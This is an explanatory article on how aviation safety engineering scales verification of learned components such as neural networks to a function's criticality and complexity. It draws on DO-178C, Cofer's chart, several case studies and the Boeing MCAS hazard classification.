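# Matching verification effort to criticality and complexity: when learned components can be treated as black boxes

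## Learned components and what verifying them means

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Learned components can spot debris on a runway in camera images, estimate how much life a machine part has left, or advise a pilot on the best cruising altitude. Verifying a component means producing evidence about its behaviour, and somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough before the component goes into an aircraft, a train, a car or a plant. Safety engineers scale this work to criticality, meaning how severe the consequences are if the function fails or misbehaves, and complexity, meaning how hard the component's behaviour is to cover or analyse. When little verification is needed, they may treat the component as a black box, judging it only by its outputs for given inputs. Civil aviation has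 set out this approach most clearly, and most of the vocabulary comes from there.

### A trained network as a fixed function

Most of the learned components under discussion are neural networks. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) defines a network as a mathematical function with many inputs and outputs, composed of many small functions called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple activation function. A common choice returns the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. With weights of 0.5 and −1, inputs of 4 and 1 give an output of 1, while inputs of 4 and 3 give a sum of −1 and so an output of 0. Neurons sit in layers, each feeding the next. Networks vary widely in size. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), the final report of an aerospace industry project on machine learning, describes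 a collision-avoidance network with five inputs, five outputs and 300 neurons in between; a network for the textbook exercise of reading handwritten digits may have 630,016 neurons.

To train a network, engineers supply labelled examples, choose the architecture (the number and arrangement of layers) and define a loss function, a formula that scores how wrong an output is. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights step by step to lower the score. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) point out in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* that this process produces values in memory and no new code.

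Engineers can freeze a network's weights once training ends. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) covers only frozen networks, because a network that keeps adjusting itself in flight adds more complexity. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also distinguishes "learned" from "learning" systems and will begin with learned ones.

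A frozen network is deterministic. It applies the same arithmetic to every input, so the same input always gives the same output. Bezzecchi and colleagues call such outputs "neither random nor unpredictable". When engineers attach a probability to a frozen network, they usually mean how often it will be wrong on the inputs it receives in service. Networks are trained on powerful computers but fly on small ones, and differences between the two can shift results slightly, so the copy that flies needs its own checks.

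No readable document describes what a learned component will output across all its possible inputs, although anyone can compute its output for a single input. If a collision-avoidance network turns left when an intruder approaches from the right, nobody wrote a rule telling it to do so, and the behavior results from all its weights together.

### How engineers verify conventional software

Airborne software has to satisfy DO-178C, a guidance document that lists objectives for developers to meet. It rests on the same ideas as its predecessor, DO-178B, and *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen et al., 2001) explains those ideas. Verification has to show that the software performs its intended function completely and correctly. It also has to show that the software contains no unintended function, which is harder.

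The work starts from written high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. Developers refine these into low-level requirements, which are precise enough for a programmer to write code without further information. For example, "Set x to twice y" is a low-level requirement that a programmer can meet with 2 × y, y + y or y ÷ 0.5. In requirements-based testing, testers choose ordinary and abnormal inputs for each requirement, run the software and compare its outputs with the required results.

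Tracing links code to requirements. In its simplest form, as Aravantinos and Diehl show, a trace is a comment above a piece of code giving the identifier of the requirement it implements. Engineers follow these links in both directions. A requirement with no linked code suggests that someone forgot to implement it, while code with no linked requirement may be superfluous or add an unwanted function.

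Structural coverage measures how much of the code the requirements-based tests have exercised. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program that misbehaves only when its input equals one particular 32-bit number. A random test has about one chance in 4.3 billion of hitting that number, and a tester working from the requirements has no reason to try it. But a coverage tool will list the line that no test ran. The engineers then have to explain whether the tests missed something, the requirements left something out, or the code should not be there.

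Coverage criteria differ in strictness. Statement coverage is weak because it only requires every statement to run at least once. Hayhurst and colleagues give a short program containing the test "x is greater than 1 and y equals 0". One set of inputs runs every statement in it but would not reveal that the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". Decision coverage requires each decision to come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the strictest criterion in aviation, also requires tests showing that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. Under MC/DC, a decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while trying every combination would take 2ⁿ. Real avionics code has included decisions with 36 conditions, for which the minimum is 37 tests, compared with about 69 billion for every combination.

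According to Redman and colleagues, requirements-driven tests and a design that can be inspected combine to support the claims that the software does what its designers intended and that it does nothing else.

### Levels A to E

The amount of this work a developer must do depends on the development assurance level (DAL), a grade based on how severe the effects of a failure could be. The severities and probabilities below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for transport airplanes. Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) describes how the DAL letters match the severities, and the coverage column follows the tutorial by Hayhurst and colleagues.

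| Level | Severity | Typical effect | Tolerable probability per flight hour | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the airplane | 10⁻⁹ or less | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ or less | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | Statement |
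| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; physical discomfort | 10⁻³ or less, for reference only | None |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | None |

Rushby reconstructs the origin of the 10⁻⁹ figure from a hypothetical fleet of 100 aircraft of one type. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, the fleet flies about 10⁷ hours in total. If each carries 10 systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in 10 ways, there are 100 possible failure conditions per aircraft. For none of them to occur in the fleet's life, each must have a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

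The probabilities in the table, such as one in a billion hours for level A, apply to failure conditions of aircraft systems and are not measured failure rates of software. Redman and colleagues write that, within the safety assessment, engineers judge the contribution of software only qualitatively. The engineers assume that the prescribed process is good enough to keep design errors from contributing to the hazard. Rushby counts 66 objectives in DO-178B for level A, 65 for level B, 57 for level C and 28 for level D. From level B to level A, the tolerable failure rate falls by a factor of 100. The developer has to meet one more objective, MC/DC, and follow stricter rules on who may check the work, but no calculation connects these additions to the lower rate.

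Rushby asks how more evidence of correctness can give assurance of a lower failure rate, which he calls a conundrum. His answer, which builds on earlier work in reliability theory, is that extra assurance raises the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it operates. That probability is a degree of belief, and he concedes that the question has received "scant attention". An assurance level therefore prescribes how rigorous the work must be, on the assumption that more rigour makes failure less likely. Decades of experience support that assumption for conventional software, but learned components have no such record yet.

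### Why tracing and coverage fail for a network

Tracing is the first thing to fail for learned components. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map a network's weights to the specific functions it performs, because a training algorithm set the weights and people cannot interpret them directly. Aravantinos and Diehl place the problem a step earlier, in the low-level requirements. Engineers use a network because every attempt to break "find the pedestrian" into steps precise enough to program has fallen short. On this view, the obstacle lies more in the task than in the technology. That seems right, since a network trained to imitate an existing algorithm is an easier case because the algorithm supplies the correct answer for any input.

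Where no algorithm exists, data take the place of the missing requirements. Aravantinos and Diehl propose treating the training set, the architecture and the training settings as substitutes for low-level requirements, and tracing each image to an item in a description of the domain, such as "roundabout" or "one-way street". This would justify including each image but would not explain how the trained weights process it. The data also never fully specify the required behaviour, because, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes, nobody can collect an example of every possible combination of inputs.

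Structural coverage fails differently, because developers can achieve it at once and learn nothing from it. A network's code consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, with hardly any branches, so almost any input runs all of it. For most of the networks that Pei and colleagues examined, one randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage, while fewer than 10% of the neurons produced an output above the chosen threshold. In the program with the hidden 32-bit number, a tool could flag the separate line that produced the bad behaviour, but in a network, good and bad behaviour run through the same lines and differ only in the numbers.

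Pei and colleagues proposed measuring neuron coverage instead of line coverage. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that a set of tests drives above a threshold. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022), which itself proposes a neuron-based testing method, reports an earlier finding that higher neuron coverage may not be a meaningful goal, and that pursuing it left testers with fewer of the test inputs they were looking for. Another problem is that an engineer can read an untested line of code and compare it with a requirement, but usually can't do this with an inactive neuron.

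Requirements-based testing still applies, at least at the high level, because a network has high-level requirements like any other software. But the pass criterion changes because, as Aravantinos and Diehl note, nobody can expect a network to pass every test when the tasks people give to networks do not allow perfect performance.

### Unintended behaviour

Without tracing and coverage, developers can no longer show that the software has no unintended behaviour, meaning behaviour that no requirement specifies and that tests may not reveal. Such behaviour comes from extra or mistaken code in conventional software, but training can introduce it into a network without anyone noticing.

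A component's operational design domain (ODD) is the stated range of conditions and inputs in which it is meant to work. For a network with a few numerical inputs, the ODD can be a list of minimum and maximum values. For a driver assistance system, in an example from the National Academies, it might be freeways in daytime and good weather. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) distinguishes three forms of unintended behaviour by where the input lies in relation to the ODD and the training data.

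A learned component can generalise poorly to inputs that are inside the ODD but between its training points. Training optimises outputs only at the sampled points. Elsewhere, safety depends on the smoothness assumption that an input between two examples will get an output between theirs. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that classifies pictures as cars or faces and mistakes a face with a red nose for a car. A random test set would contain very few such faces, so testing would probably miss the error.

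Instability means that a small disturbance of a familiar input causes a large change in the output. The same researchers found an example in a network that steers a car. Its output was a correct left turn for one image of a road, but a right turn into the guardrail for a slightly darker version of the same image. They found the pair with a search built to expose such failures, so the result shows that these inputs exist but not how often a driver would encounter one.

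The third form, a lack of robustness, appears near the edge of the ODD. For the freeway system, that edge might be dusk or the first minutes of rain. Cofer compares such conditions to the abnormal inputs that testers already try on conventional software.

The term has no single settled meaning. In the FAA's usage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report it, output counts as unintended behaviour only when the input is outside the ODD. The turn into the guardrail would then be an error within intended behaviour, to be limited by statistical measures. In Cofer's wider sense, it is something to search for and rule out. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the name "learning assurance" to the planned checks on data, training and the trained model that are meant to fill the gap, and its definition requires sufficient generalisation and robustness.

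### Testing, inspection and proof

Black-box testing uses only a network's inputs and outputs. It requires no understanding of the weights, so it works on a network of any size, and it needs less change than any other part of conventional practice to apply to learned components. The results cover only the inputs tried, unless testers sample inputs as they occur in service and generalize statistically. Each test also needs a known correct answer. For images, people usually have to supply these answers by hand, and Pei and colleagues note that even experts struggle to label some data, such as programs that may be malicious.

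Inspection of internals uses the network's weights and the values inside it. Conventional software can largely be inspected by reading the code, but networks tend to need tools, such as DeepXplore, which Pei and colleagues built. DeepXplore takes several networks trained separately for the same task and starts from an input on which they agree. It computes how small changes to the input would move the outputs and neuron values, then alters the input step by step until one network disagrees with the others and idle neurons become active. The disagreement indicates an error without the need for a human label. On average, the tool took about a second on a laptop to produce an input that exposed an error. This kind of search is good at finding faults, but it cannot show that none remain, and it will miss any mistake that all the networks share.

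Formal verification is mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated range, including inputs no tester would think of. Cofer reports that engineers used a proof tool called Marabou on a collision-avoidance network. The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also showed that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which was unintended. This kind of proof requires a property that can be written in terms of the inputs and a network small enough to analyse. Camera-based networks tend to meet neither condition. It is not clear how to specify formally that an image contains a car, and the National Academies concluded in 2025 that the available methods do not scale to large, deep networks, which leaves their developers to rely on testing.

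## The two scales and the method each combination calls for

Whether testing is enough for a learned component depends on what the component does in the aircraft. In May 2023, Darren Cofer of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace illustrated this with a chart that arranges possible uses of machine learning by criticality and complexity. Cofer had earlier helped write aviation's guidance on using formal methods to verify software. The uses on his chart include recommending a flight level, measuring fuel, monitoring equipment health, avoiding collisions, inspecting parts for visible defects and landing by camera.

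Cofer named two places to start. The first is low criticality, meaning level D, where a failure has only minor effects. At this level the software is treated as a black box. The developer tests that it meets its requirements but provides very little information about how it works inside and none about unintended behaviour. Cofer thinks a regulator might also want to see the ODD, the training data, the verification data and a basic description of the architecture. His one-line example of such a description gives the number of layers, the activation function and the software used to train the network.

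The second place to start is with low-complexity networks, which Cofer considers usable at every criticality level up to A. These networks have a simple ODD or a small model, and their inputs are a few sensor values with known ranges, never images. For levels A to C, the developer must carry out a full learning assurance process, which includes rigorously controlling the data and demonstrating generalisation, stability and robustness. The developer must also justify the claim that the network has no unintended behaviour. Cofer accepts formal proof, conventional mathematical reasoning, or training and test data dense enough to leave almost no gaps. He concludes that complex networks cannot yet meet these objectives.

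These starting points leave out much of what makes machine learning attractive. Cofer notes that deep networks are good at perception, which is also the hardest thing to verify. For simple functions, engineers already have alternatives to machine learning and choose a network to save memory or computing time.

### Earlier attempts to sort the uses

Parts of this reasoning predate the chart. AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), an industry report by Redman and colleagues, treats learned components as black-box software. Citing a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli, it concludes that testing alone cannot practically give the confidence that safety-critical functions need. It recommends run-time assurance, an architecture in which a conventionally developed monitor watches the learned component and switches to a backup when the component's behaviour becomes unsafe. AVSI left formal methods to follow-on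 research because proof tools for networks, though improving quickly, had not yet been demonstrated on real systems.

*Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, a later conference paper by Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues, gives a more optimistic account of the same report. It presents proof and backup controllers as the report's two recommendations and attaches conditions to each. Proof requires a small network, a formally stated property, and restricted inputs and outputs. A backup controller requires a conventional algorithm for the same problem that can reliably assess what the learned component is doing.

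The paper also says that pure testing is infeasible for *complex* AI, while AVSI's argument depends on criticality. The two claims lead to different conclusions about a small network in a critical function. Ordinary testing on sampled inputs would not be enough for that network, but its developers could test nearly every input or prove properties for all inputs, which developers of a large image network cannot do.

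Schweiger and colleagues then sort AI applications by how close they are to certification. They consider an application ready if its failure has no safety effect (level E) or if engineers can test all its inputs and states. They also consider an application ready if it runs inside a run-time assurance architecture, even if it keeps learning in flight, provided that engineers can build the monitor and backup by methods regulators already accept. They rate small networks with formal proofs as only almost ready, because nobody had certified one and they knew of no proof tool qualified for the job. Applications that take images or speech as input are not ready unless a monitor can supervise them.

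Cofer's chart goes further than this list at the low-criticality end. A level E component needs no certification, so it can be treated as a black box without a regulator's agreement. A failure at level D has a slight effect on safety, and the component can be treated as a black box only if a regulator accepts black-box tests as sufficient evidence.

### Why two scales are needed

Criticality determines how much doubt about a component's behaviour is tolerable. Complexity determines which methods can remove the doubt.

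Suppose a network has passed 10,000 tests on inputs sampled from its operational design domain (ODD). Some doubt remains about how it behaves on the inputs that weren't tested. If the network only advises a pilot, the worst outcome may be a poor suggestion that the pilot ignores, and the developer can accept that doubt. If a wrong output could cause a crash, the developer has to show what the network does across the whole ODD.

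This is feasible for some networks. With three numerical inputs, each divided into 200 steps, a computer can run a small network on all eight million combinations. The narrow gaps between steps remain untested, but a proof or a mathematical argument about how fast the output can change may cover them. A network that takes an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible images, and no test programme could cover a meaningful fraction of them.

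A low score on one scale therefore cannot replace a low score on the other. A critical function needs just as much evidence when it is simple, though simplicity makes that evidence obtainable. A large network is no better understood when its criticality is low. Aerospace America's *Myths Busted* quotes Cofer as saying, in 2025, that "the main way AI systems are unsafe is through unintended behaviors". Black-box testing at level D does not address this danger directly. The case for allowing it is that a failure would have small consequences, so the case depends on the judgment of whoever assessed those consequences.

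### The framework as a decision procedure

Cofer did not set out a step-by-step procedure, but his two starting points imply one:

1. Work out the most severe effect that a wrong or missing output could have on the aircraft, and assign the level from A to E.
2. At level E, require no assurance evidence.
3. At level D, test the component against its requirements as a black box, and document its ODD, data and basic architecture.
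4. At level C or above, check whether the component takes only a few bounded numerical inputs. If it does, carry out full learning assurance and justify the absence of unintended behaviour.
5. If a component at level C or above takes images or is otherwise too complex, do not rely on evidence about the model alone. Simplify the model, give it a less critical role, or add a monitor and backup.

The question about criticality comes first because complexity appears to make no difference to the evidence needed at levels D and E. Cofer sets no limit on complexity at level D, but his sample architecture there is a small network, and a regulator might well hesitate over a very large one.

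Cofer's definition of low complexity, a simple ODD or a small model, is also ambiguous. A large network with three numerical inputs has a simple ODD. Dense testing would work on it, because the number of test cases depends only on the inputs, but a proof might fail because the effort also grows with the network's size. A tiny network that reads images is a small model, but his exclusion of images seems to rule it out.

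The framework is least settled for complex models at level C. Cofer asks for full learning assurance there, but thinks complex networks cannot yet achieve it. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) say the first issue of the industry standard they are drafting covers non-adaptive models trained on labelled examples, up to level C.

### A cruise-altitude adviser

Collins developed a small network that recommends the best cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so a bad recommendation has minor effects, which puts the function at level D. The procedure then calls for black-box testing and basic documentation. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins and the FAA agreed on a method of compliance along these lines.

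The adviser would also count as simple, because it is a compact network that replaces a slow conventional algorithm, and that algorithm can supply correct answers to test against. Collins picked an easy case on purpose. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Kyle Ford of Collins said at a panel that the function "wasn't a new capability" and that the goal was to test the certification path. The agreement shows that a regulator will accept a learned component that is both simple and non-critical. It is much weaker evidence that a regulator would accept a large image network at level D, even though the procedure treats both networks alike.

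The outcome would also change if Collins connected the same network directly to the autopilot. The network's weights and test results would stay the same, but no pilot would check for a bad altitude before the aircraft acted on it. If the safety assessment then put the function at level C or above, black-box tests would no longer be enough, and Collins would have to justify the absence of unintended behaviour.

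### A collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is one of the uses on Cofer's chart. Schweiger and colleagues rate the failure of a system that senses and avoids other aircraft as potentially catastrophic, which corresponds to level A and rules out black-box testing. The network version of ACAS Xu takes only a few numbers as input, such as distance and heading, so the method for low-complexity models is available.

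The route can also end in failure. Engineers used Marabou to analyse a network that did not turn away from an oncoming intruder. Such a network cannot pass, because its developers cannot justify claiming that it has no unintended behaviour. They would have to retrain it or restrict its use, and then repeat the analysis.

Any such proof assumes that the inputs are correct. A transponder on the other aircraft can report its position, but some aircraft carry none. Schweiger and colleagues expect that unmanned aircraft will need AI to detect these aircraft by combining camera, radar and laser data. The detection network would be complex even if the network that chooses the turn were simple, and a proof about the turn would not help if the detection network missed the other aircraft. Engineers therefore have to judge the complexity of each learned component rather than the function as a whole.

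Cofer's statement that this route supports levels up to A describes what the methods might achieve, and no accepted standard supports it yet. In September 2025, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer reported that the working group on the draft standard had not agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B. Their paper, which does not revise the chart, describes the FAA's strategy as starting with narrow, less critical uses and expanding as confidence grows.

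MathWorks, which makes engineering software, describes a Collins technique for networks with few, bounded inputs. The technique divides the input space into regions and uses formal verification to check that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each one. If every region passes, the developers have a guarantee for the whole input space, whereas statistical methods would give only a level of confidence.

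### Landing by camera

Schweiger and colleagues rate a malfunction in visual navigation, which includes runway detection, as catastrophic, so black-box testing is not enough for a network that finds the runway in camera images. Full learning assurance is not yet possible for such a network either, because its inputs are images. The remaining options all change the system around the network or the network's role.

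Airbus used such protection when it demonstrated a vision-based take-off with an A350. Safety pilots were on board, and the instrument landing system, which guides aircraft by radio signals, was available as a backup. At an airport with that equipment, a monitor could compare the camera network's output with the radio guidance. At an airport without it, the camera would be more valuable, but the monitor would have less information to check it against. More generally, according to AVSI, industry wants machine learning for new functions that conventional technology cannot perform, and these are the hardest functions for a conventional monitor to supervise.

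However, a monitor may not need to repeat the network's task. AVSI discusses an image classifier that helps an autopilot avoid obstacles. Engineers do not know how to detect the classifier's misidentifications reliably during a flight, but they can use well-understood techniques to check that the aircraft stays a safe distance from any object. This check verifies that the network is not putting the aircraft in danger, but it does not verify what the network has learned. It also requires a separate source of information about where the objects are.

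In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues test a structured safety argument on an AI system that aligns aircraft with the runway. The approach helps identify failure conditions that come from using AI, but it does not provide the missing evidence of how an image network behaves on untested images.

### The same scales applied to 70 papers

Cofer placed a handful of examples on his chart. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) applied the same two scales to the research literature in *ML meets aerospace*. They searched two databases, found 246 articles and selected 70 for detailed analysis. Flight management and operation accounted for 39% of the applications, predictive maintenance for 34%, security and surveillance for 23% and air traffic management for 4%.

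Luettig and colleagues judged criticality by the impact of a potential failure, much as Cofer did. They judged complexity by the algorithm and the amount of data involved, while Cofer looks mainly at the inputs and the size of the model. The two complexity measures will often agree, since image networks score high on both. They could disagree about a small network with five inputs that learned from an enormous set of simulated flights. The amount of data would raise its score on the first measure, but it would still be simple by Cofer's. Cofer's measure is more useful for choosing a verification method because it reflects what the verifier has to cover.

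Computer vision applications clustered where complexity and criticality were both high. Luettig and colleagues classified only three of the applications as hazardous. These counts cover what researchers publish about, not what manufacturers are installing, but they support Cofer's view that much of the interest lies in the hardest part of the chart.

Luettig and colleagues call uses with low criticality and low complexity the "low-hanging fruit", but warn that a simple function may not earn back the cost of certifying it. They see more promise in complex uses with low criticality. Developers could try out assurance methods there without putting anyone at much risk, and later apply them to critical functions with greater commercial value. An image network that helps mechanics look for defects might be a suitable test case if people checked its findings.

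The proposal has a weakness if regulators follow Cofer's approach to level D. Developers would need only black-box tests, so the testing ground would produce useful experience only if they or the regulators chose to do more than level D requires. With black-box tests alone, they would learn how often the network failed in service, but not whether a method for ruling out unintended behaviour works.

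Luettig and colleagues also built a system that shows how the evidence needed for a single design changes with the level. Their networks identify what is plugged into an aircraft computer from measurements of how voltage varies with current. The system can control cabin lighting, at level D, or emergency lighting, at level A. They checked their work against EASA's draft guidance and listed 13 objectives they had not covered. They would have to meet seven of these at level A but not at level D, including one that requires quantified limits on how well the model generalises.

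The system is very small by machine learning standards, but it still behaved unexpectedly. The network that identifies a light's colour has a single hidden layer and made no mistakes on the training and validation data. When Luettig and colleagues connected motors or left the socket empty, it still output a colour every time, usually with 100% confidence. A second network, included to reject unfamiliar devices, caught these cases. It missed a different type of green light whose electrical behaviour resembled that of a blue one, and the system classified it as blue. In the cabin, such an error would give a light the wrong colour. Operating some other device as a light could start a fire, which Luettig and colleagues rate as catastrophic.

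## How a function's criticality is set, and how it can be set too low

Engineers find the level of an aircraft function through a functional hazard assessment, a systematic study of what would happen if the function failed or misbehaved. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's account of a Boeing 737 MAX crash, describes the method. Engineers begin early, before they have settled on a design, so that the results can shape it. In outline, they:

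1. List the functions of the aircraft, and then those of each system.
2. List the failure conditions of each function, meaning the ways it could stop working or work wrongly.
3. Judge the effect of each failure condition on the aircraft, its crew and its passengers.
4. Take the worst effect as the severity of the function, which gives the level from A to E.
5. Pass the level down to the hardware and software that perform the function.

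The third step depends on judgment. Engineers draw on accident data, regulators' guidance, earlier designs and the opinions of flight crews, but they have no formula for assigning a class to an effect. For example, a failure is hazardous rather than major if it causes so much work or distress that the crew can't be relied on to perform its tasks accurately. The class therefore often depends on what engineers expect pilots to do.

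### One lighting system at two levels

Luettig and colleagues built ADIMA, a lighting system that identifies connected devices and detects whether each has degraded. They analyzed its failures one by one.

If ADIMA detects no devices, the lights stay off. This has no safety effect for the cabin lights, because the emergency lights give enough illumination, but it is hazardous when ADIMA runs the emergency lights themselves. Getting a light's colour wrong has no safety effect. Reporting a working light as broken is minor because it only leads to early maintenance, while reporting a broken light as working is major because the system then relies on a light that won't turn on. Operating some other device as a light is catastrophic because it could start a fire.

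The fire hazard explains why emergency lighting is at level A, since losing the lights would only justify level B. It also makes level D for cabin lighting hard to defend, because the assessment does not restrict the hazard to emergency lighting, and a wrongly identified motor could presumably overheat in either system. Classifying each system by its worst effect would then put both at level A. Level D would need a further argument, for example that the hardware limits the current to a safe value. A developer who chose black-box testing because cabin lights are only a convenience would overlook the harm that a failure could do.

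### Advising a pilot or replacing one

A network's criticality also depends on who acts on its output. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, assesses a system that uses a network to find other aircraft in camera images. It considers the system both as an adviser to a pilot and as part of an autonomous aircraft.

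| Failure | Adviser to a pilot | Autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Detection stops, and the system reports the failure | Minor | Minor, or hazardous if another aircraft poses a threat |
| Detection stops without warning, no threat nearby | Major | Hazardous |
| Detection stops without warning, threat nearby | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Output is misleading and nobody notices | Major, or hazardous with a threat nearby | Catastrophic |

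The worst effect corresponds to level B for the adviser and level A for the autonomous aircraft. A function can therefore be critical even if it only advises the pilot. A pilot can reject a poor recommendation from the cruise-altitude adviser, but a pilot who gets no warning of an approaching aircraft may have no advice to reject and little time to see the aircraft unaided.

### Lower levels through architecture

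Under ARP4754, the industry's guidance on developing aircraft systems, engineers can build a function from parts with lower levels than its own, provided the parts are independent. For example, two independent level B channels can together serve a level A function. Engineers call this "DALgebra".

The rule depends on the channels failing independently, because even a few shared failures greatly reduce the benefit of a second channel. Suppose each of two channels gives a wrong output once in 1,000 uses. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong together about once in a million uses. If a tenth of each channel's errors come from a cause that affects both, they will be wrong together about once in 10,000 uses, or 100 times as often.

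For conventional software, engineers reduce shared errors by using different processors, compilers, programming languages or development methods. Luettig and colleagues tried something similar with the emergency version of ADIMA, which has at least two detection modules built on different hardware. One module's networks were trained on voltages measured at fixed currents, and the other's on measurements at fixed voltages. An error in one network or one hardware design should not disable every module.

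These precautions might not help with the green light that ADIMA mistook for a blue one, because both kinds of measurement could lead to the same mistake. Luettig and colleagues ask how engineers could make networks sufficiently different in their training data, settings, architecture and starting weights. They conclude that standards bodies still need to evaluate whether DALgebra works for learned components, because no one has proved that independence holds or that a system can reliably identify the faulty component.

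Regulators have been cautious for similar reasons. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow a lower level just because a learned component is one part of a larger system. It cites limited operating experience and the lack of accepted assurance techniques, and at first it will not accept learned components at levels A or B. The FAA likewise did not lower the level of the network in the cruise-altitude adviser for being a sub-component. This had little effect on Collins, because the whole function was only at level D. It would matter much more to a developer who wanted to put a level C network inside a level A system.

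Developers may also add a monitor to try to justify a lower criticality level for the network. Cima and colleagues argue that even a perfect monitor would only detect the network's failures, not ensure that the network does its job. They recommend a high level for both the network and the software that tracks its detections and checks its inputs, but leave open whether future work could justify some credit for a monitor.

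### How Boeing classified MCAS

A black-box approach is justified only if the criticality level that permits it was set correctly. The best-documented example of a level set too low involves conventional software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX. Larger engines had changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When an angle-of-attack sensor gave a high reading, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down.

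In late 2012, Boeing used a flight simulator to assess what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not, and classed the failure as major. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, lists four assumptions that Boeing made:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
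- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
- Pilots would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised in training.

Boeing made the same assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance. But Boeing did not test them under realistic conditions in the simulator. Its engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have, without simulating the faulty sensor reading that might trigger MCAS. So the test pilots did not face the other effects of such a reading, including airspeed and altitude warnings and a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall.

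The classification also reduced the analysis Boeing had to do. KNKT explains that a failure classified as major did not require a fault tree, which traces a failure condition back to the faults that could cause it. Boeing did not produce one for unwanted MCAS activation. A fault tree would probably have highlighted that one bad sensor alone could cause it.

In March 2016, Boeing raised the maximum stabilizer movement that MCAS could command at low speed to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original limit of 0.6, but kept the function's overall rating at major. KNKT gives two accounts of the reassessment. In one, pilots tried the larger movement in the simulator and rated it minor, and Boeing left the overall rating unchanged because the high-speed case was worse and had barely changed. In the other, the simulations covered only the 0.6-degree limit. KNKT also found that Boeing had not considered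 MCAS activating repeatedly because of a fault.

On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, one sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered most of these movements but not the last few, and all 189 people on board died. Another 157 people died on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019 after a similar sensor error.

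A different Lion Air crew had encountered the same fault the day before the first crash. After several unwanted movements, the captain switched off the electric trim, and the crew flew on to the destination. Pilots could therefore recover, but the classification was valid only if they could do so reliably. The NTSB found that the crews on all three flights responded differently and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes KNKT's conclusion that the assumptions were "incorrect and inconsistent with the FHA [functional hazard assessment] classification of Major".

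When it later reviewed the aircraft, the FAA (2022) treated the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of stabilizer movement as separate safety issues. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing also had to submit fault trees for MCAS, and the board accepted the company's completed safety assessment, dated August 2020.

MCAS responded to a false reading as its designers had intended, so more software testing against the same requirements would probably not have prevented the accidents. The lesson for learned components is that a low criticality level exempts developers from the analysis most likely to show that the level is wrong. This effect is especially strong between levels C and D in Cofer's approach, because developers at level D no longer have to justify the absence of unintended behaviour.

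### Pilots who stop checking

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an obvious malfunction. The argument that an advisory system is non-critical often depends on a more demanding assumption, that pilots will keep checking advice that is nearly always right.

Cima and colleagues state that their classes for the advisory traffic detector hold only if the crew stays as alert to other aircraft as it would be without the system. They did not test whether crews stay that alert. If pilots come to rely on the detector and look outside less, a silent failure could have the effects listed for the autonomous aircraft, and the function would in practice be at level A instead of level B.

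There is little direct evidence on how airline pilots would behave. Luettig and colleagues wrote in 2024 that commercial aircraft did not yet contain AI components, so there was no airline service record to study. Drivers using partial automation are a rough comparison, because they are expected to step in when it fails. Luettig and colleagues cite about 400 US crashes involving such systems between June 2021 and May 2022. Human supervision therefore does not prevent every crash, but we cannot tell from this figure how many happened because drivers trusted the system too much, or whether the same drivers would have crashed less without it.

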